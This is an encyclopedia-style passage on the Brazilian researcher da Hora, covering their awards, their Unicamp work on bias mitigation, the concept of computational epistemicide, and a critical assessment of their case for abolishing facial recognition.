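Da Hora was also named to 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, a list from the network Women in AI Ethics intended to recognise women and non-binary people who have made exceptional contributions to ethics and diversity in AI. The museum dates the list to 2020, while others give 2021. It may have come out late in 2020 under the next year's name, but this is a guess.

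According to secondary accounts, da Hora received the Sabiá Award from the Cambridge University Brazilian Society in 2022 and a place that year on the Powerlist 100 of Bantumen, a magazine about Black culture in the Portuguese-speaking world. The accounts give no reason for either honour, and both still need confirmation from the society and the magazine.

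## Research at Unicamp: from reducing bias to rejecting facial recognition

Da Hora's research has moved away from the adviser's assumption that an institution will use technology better if it gets good advice. According to secondary accounts, their work at Unicamp concerned bias mitigation, which uses technical methods to reduce differences in a model's errors between groups of people. For example, if a facial recognition system wrongly matches one in 1,000 white women and five in 1,000 Black women, an engineer might add training photographs until the second figure also falls to one. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, Da Hora (2026) argues that institutions should refuse such a system even after this repair.

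The shift was less sudden than this suggests. *Ética em IA*, an undergraduate thesis at PUC-Rio (da Hora, 2021), already described algorithmic racism as a structural problem rather than a technical one. (Its date also suggests that 2023 is too late for da Hora's graduation.) The thesis connected computer science with critical race theory, which studies how laws and institutions maintain racial inequality, without promising a solution. Da Hora therefore probably came to Unicamp already doubting technical fixes, but without a step-by-step argument about the technology.

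### Two master's degrees

Da Hora took a master's in artificial intelligence at Unicamp's Institute of Computing. They were still a student there in September 2025, when their essay "Contra a métrica do mundo" ("Against the Metric of the World") appeared in *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special magazine issue on AI sponsored by Fundação Itaú. They had the degree by January 2026, according to the author's note in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga* (da Hora, 2026), an essay in the journal Arcos Design. The author's notes in both essays mention a second Unicamp master's, in science and technology policy, which da Hora had not finished by January 2026. This second degree suits the direction of their research, since whether a welfare office should demand a face scan is a question of policy as much as engineering.

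The dissertation for the first degree is hard to trace, and da Hora doesn't cite it in either 2026 publication. According to secondary accounts, da Hora did the research at Unicamp's Recod.ai laboratory, on bias mitigation in computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images. It is unclear which mitigation methods, if any, da Hora tested. Da Hora reportedly also co-wrote a chapter on bias mitigation, but its title and date are unconfirmed.

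Sandra Avila, a professor at the institute and probably da Hora's supervisor, had worked on the subject before. *Mitigando Vieses no Aprendizado de Máquina* (Ruback, Carvalho and Avila, 2022), a paper on mitigating bias in machine learning, is subtitled "a socio-technical analysis", so da Hora probably had colleagues who already saw bias as more than a technical matter.

Da Hora and Avila then wrote with the anthropologist Marisol Marini about what counts as ethics in the development of facial recognition. Marini and colleagues use actor-network theory, which studies how people and objects produce a result together. They argue that ethics covers more than a technology's direct, visible effects. On this view, even if a camera never caused a wrongful arrest, its developers would have to answer for earlier choices, such as how similar two photographs must be for the software to label them as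 the same person.

### What computational epistemicide means

Epistemicide is the destruction of a people's knowledge, or the denial of their standing as knowers. The first sense comes from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who wrote about how colonial powers destroyed other peoples' systems of knowledge. A colonial government commits epistemicide in this sense if it bans a people's medicine and the recipes die out. In a 2005 doctoral thesis, the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro shifted the focus to the people who hold knowledge, arguing that racism produces the Black subject as "non-being" by denying Black people authority as knowers. Doctors deny a Black midwife this authority when they ignore her warning that a birth is going wrong, even if her people's medical recipes survive. Da Hora builds mainly on Carneiro and also draws on the Black feminist scholar Angela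 Figueiredo.

Computational epistemicide is da Hora's term for epistemicide carried out through technical choices in data, models, metrics and infrastructure. The essay in the Fundação Itaú issue divides it into four layers, which can be illustrated by a loan application from a street trader who has paid into a neighbourhood savings club every month for ten years.

The first layer is data collection and ontology, or what an institution records and in which categories. The bank has no category for savings clubs. The second is modelling and representation. The bank's model represents the trader as a vector, or list of numbers, based on schooling, postcode and credit history, which leaves out the ten years of payments. The third is metrics and optimisation. Engineers train the model to make as few errors as possible on past borrowers, so a trader who resembles few of them looks risky. The last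 layer is governance and infrastructure. The bank controls and profits from the data the model used, which the trader can't see or correct.

Adding the savings clubs' records to the bank's data would fix this case, which shows that bias mitigation can address much of the first two layers. But the bank would still decide what the records meant, and the clubs' members, who know which of them can be trusted with money, would still have no say. Bias usually means unequal errors or outcomes between groups. Computational epistemicide could persist even in a model with equal error rates, because it concerns who decides what counts as knowledge in the system.

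Da Hora illustrates the difference with police data, which show where officers patrolled and whom they chose to arrest, as well as where crime happened. A model that predicts reoffending with 95% accuracy may therefore be predicting police behaviour, and making it more accurate would only improve those predictions.

The essay's historical argument is weaker. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and da Hora concludes that machine learning carries this inheritance in its basic logic. But people can use a method against its inventor's purposes. Da Hora does so in the 2026 paper, citing tests by the US standards agency NIST that found more false matches for women of African descent than for Eastern European men. Da Hora also argues that gradient descent, which trains a model through many small adjustments, is incompatible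 with radical social change. This is closer to a play on words, since the size of the steps in a calculation is unrelated to how fast a society can change.

One obvious objection to the word "epistemicide" is that surveillance cameras make Black people more visible, so it seems odd to describe their effect as erasure. Da Hora replies that epistemicide in Carneiro's sense takes away authority, and that a person can be watched constantly without having any say in how others know them. This answers the objection, but it makes "epistemicide" a dramatic name for a loss of authority that can happen without any knowledge dying out.

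Da Hora claims to have been the first to propose "computational epistemicide", citing their own essays from 2025 and 2026. Those citations show when da Hora began using the term in print, but someone else may have used a similar phrase earlier.

### Three kinds of image

In the Arcos Design essay, da Hora applies the concept to training, operational and platform images. People collect and label training images to teach a model. Operational images, a category from the German filmmaker Harun Farocki, guide an action instead of informing a viewer, such as pictures used to steer a missile. Platform images are the selfies, memes and protest videos that social networks filter and rank.

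A single protest could produce all three kinds of image. Suppose a student films the police and posts the video. The video is a platform image, and the network's ranking affects how many people see it. If a company copies the student's face into a dataset, the face becomes a training image. A police camera overhead produces operational images, which almost nobody looks at but which can lead to an officer being sent towards the student. In each case, the software detects edges, colours and textures but does not record why the student came.

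Da Hora says that nudity filters may treat Black bodies more strictly and that platforms may demote videos of police violence in the name of users' wellbeing. Da Hora cites only unnamed critical analyses for the first claim and no source for the second, so both are better read as hypotheses. The journal received and accepted the essay on the same day, which suggests little outside review. Da Hora presents the essay as unfinished work and says it offers no formula for correcting computer vision.

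### From a street scene to one number

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* is more definite. FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, accepted the paper for its June 2026 meeting in Montreal. Da Hora traces how a typical modern system processes a face, starting from a surveillance picture of about 2 million pixel values. The paper contains no new experiment.

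| Step | Result | What da Hora says is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and landmarking | Five reference points on the face | Body, gesture, surroundings and changing expression |
| Alignment | A standard face image of 12,544 pixels | Variation that does not fit the template |
| Embedding | 512 numbers | The context that gave the face its meaning |
| Comparison | One similarity score | The question of what a face means |
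| Threshold | Match or no match | Degrees and circumstances |

The five points usually mark the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment rotates and resizes the picture so that those points fall in standard places on a 112-by-112-pixel grid. A neural network then converts the picture into an embedding, the fixed-length list of numbers that represents the face. Engineers have trained the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

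To compare embeddings *a* and *b*, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Da Hora mistakenly puts the compression from the aligned face to the embedding at about 4,000 to 1. The aligned face has 12,544 pixels and the embedding has 512 numbers, so the ratio is about 25 to 1. Her figure fits the whole scene, where 2,000,000 pixels divided by 512 gives about 3,900. The correction matters a little, because most of the reduction happens when the software crops the face out of the street scene, before it processes the face. But the argument doesn't depend on the ratio, since a system that kept 5,000 numbers per face would be open to the same criticism.

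The calculation starts to affect people when a threshold determines what counts as a match. Suppose police compare a passer-by with a photograph of a wanted man and the similarity score is 0.42. If the threshold is 0.40, the system reports a match and an officer may stop the passer-by, but at 0.45 it reports nothing, even though the face, photograph and embedding are the same. Da Hora therefore calls the threshold a policy about which errors are acceptable, and for whom. A researcher in bias mitigation could agree and simply ask for a better threshold.

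### The case for refusal

Da Hora draws her reason for going further from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein takes bodies apart, stitches the pieces into a creature and then refuses to take responsibility for it. Da Hora compares the institution to Frankenstein and the embedding to the creature, while the person whose face went into the embedding bears the consequences. She thinks the fault lies in the method, even when everything works as intended, whereas writers on AI often use the novel to warn of inventions that escape control.

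The paper's main example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for 30 hours after a false match. When Williams said the man in the surveillance picture was someone else, an officer replied, "The computer says it's you." Da Hora also says that US police have wrongfully arrested at least eight people this way, all of them Black. She cites a 2016 report for this, but Williams was arrested in 2020, so the count needs a better source.

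The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Facial recognition replaces a face with a vector and treats closeness between vectors as identity.
2. Institutions give the vector more authority than the person, or people who know them.
3. The person can't contest the terms, such as what counts as a face or how similar is similar enough.
4. Greater accuracy changes none of this.
5. Institutions should therefore refuse facial embeddings as a basis for rights, access or suspicion.

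Da Hora calls this refusal abolition. In the 2025 essay, da Hora applied the word more broadly, to automated decisions about freedom, dignity and opportunity in general, but did not reject computing itself.

The first premise describes how the software works, and simplification alone can't be what makes it wrong. Da Hora accepts this, noting that if it were, a thermometer would be violent. But Da Hora argues that a standard face comes from a history in which some people's faces counted as normal and others' as deviations, and that the software gives nobody a way to revise that standard.

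The second and third premises are true of only some institutions. For example, a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone would have given Williams's denial more weight. The fourth is nearly true by definition, because a better embedding is still an embedding, but accuracy affects how much harm a system does. If it falsely jails one person a year instead of ten, nine people are better off. The conclusion also needs the premise that the wrong outweighs whatever good the system does.

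### A phone, a missing child and a fairer system

Unlocking a phone with facial recognition is a hard case for da Hora's argument. The owner chooses to use the feature, the phone compares the face with the owner's stored data, and anyone who dislikes this can type a passcode instead. The first premise holds, but no institution is judging the owner, who can switch the feature off.

Da Hora doesn't discuss phones in the 2026 paper. In the 2021 thesis, da Hora described people who use their faces to log in to a computer or phone as coerced into cooperating, which is an exaggeration if they could use a passcode instead. The essay in the Fundação Itaú issue has a better version of this objection, that consent means little if the alternative is losing an essential service. That would apply to a bank that accepted only face scans, but not to a phone that also accepts a passcode.

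If the harm lies in the method itself, as da Hora says, then unlocking a phone with facial recognition is harmful too. But much of the paper's explanation of why the method is wrong concerns compulsion and unequal power, which are absent when people unlock their own phones. The narrower claim that institutions shouldn't impose embeddings on people is easier to defend. It also fits the campaign for a ban, which doesn't cover phones.

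Da Hora accepts that facial recognition can help find missing children, but objects to using exceptional cases to justify a permanent system that scans whole populations, most of whom are neither missing nor suspected of anything. This is a good reply to a city that wants cameras on every corner, but a weaker one to a limited search. For example, police could compare a photograph supplied by parents only with pictures of unidentified children in hospitals and shelters, confirm any match with a DNA test and then delete the data. No crowd would be scanned, and a false match would lead to a DNA test rather than an arrest. Da Hora could argue that limited systems tend to grow, and does warn that improving the technology can help institutions justify wider use, but offers no evidence that a search like this one would expand.

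A police system with equal error rates and a right of appeal would remove two common complaints. Da Hora argues that even a system that performed equally well for everyone would still cut faces out of their context, fit them to a template and judge them by a threshold. The paper doesn't discuss a working appeal in detail. An appeal would let a person contest the result and a human overrule it, which weakens the second premise. The third would survive in part, since the person still couldn't object to the use of their face.

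Every identity system sets terms that individuals can't negotiate. A passport reduces its holder to a name, a date of birth and a photograph, and a border officer won't accept other details instead. Da Hora says that identification isn't wrong in itself, so the paper needs to explain how much control over the terms would be enough. For example, it is unclear whether da Hora would still call for abolition if the people under a camera elected a board that set the threshold and could switch the system off.

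### What could replace face scans

Da Hora proposes three alternatives. The first is self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own digital credentials and choose what to reveal. A customer could prove they were over 18 without giving a birth date or a face scan. Somebody still has to check who the customer is before issuing the credential, and people who lose their phones need a way to recover their credentials.

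The second alternative is community-based verification, in which people who know someone confirm who they are. This could suit a village where few residents have identity documents, but it would work much less well for a woman hiding from a violent family, because the people best able to vouch for her might be those she had fled. Da Hora doesn't say what would happen to someone whose community refused to help.

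The third would separate rights and services from biometric identification, using consent-based or in-person checks. It is the most practical of the three, since a welfare office can inspect documents at a counter. But in-person checks rely on human judgement, which can also be racist. Da Hora cites, among the harms of facial recognition, a figure that 81% of unjust arrests from photographic recognition in Rio involved Black people. Witnesses and victims make those errors, so they can occur without facial recognition software. An office that stopped using face scans would still need to give people a right to appeal staff decisions.

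All three alternatives help people prove who they are, but they wouldn't help police identify someone who doesn't want to be identified, such as a murder suspect caught on camera. If facial recognition were abolished, police would have to rely on witnesses, fingerprints and other evidence in such cases, and some of that evidence also leads to wrongful arrests. Da Hora accepts that identifying violent suspects is a real benefit, but she doesn't estimate how many cases would go unsolved or explain why abolition would justify leaving them unsolved.
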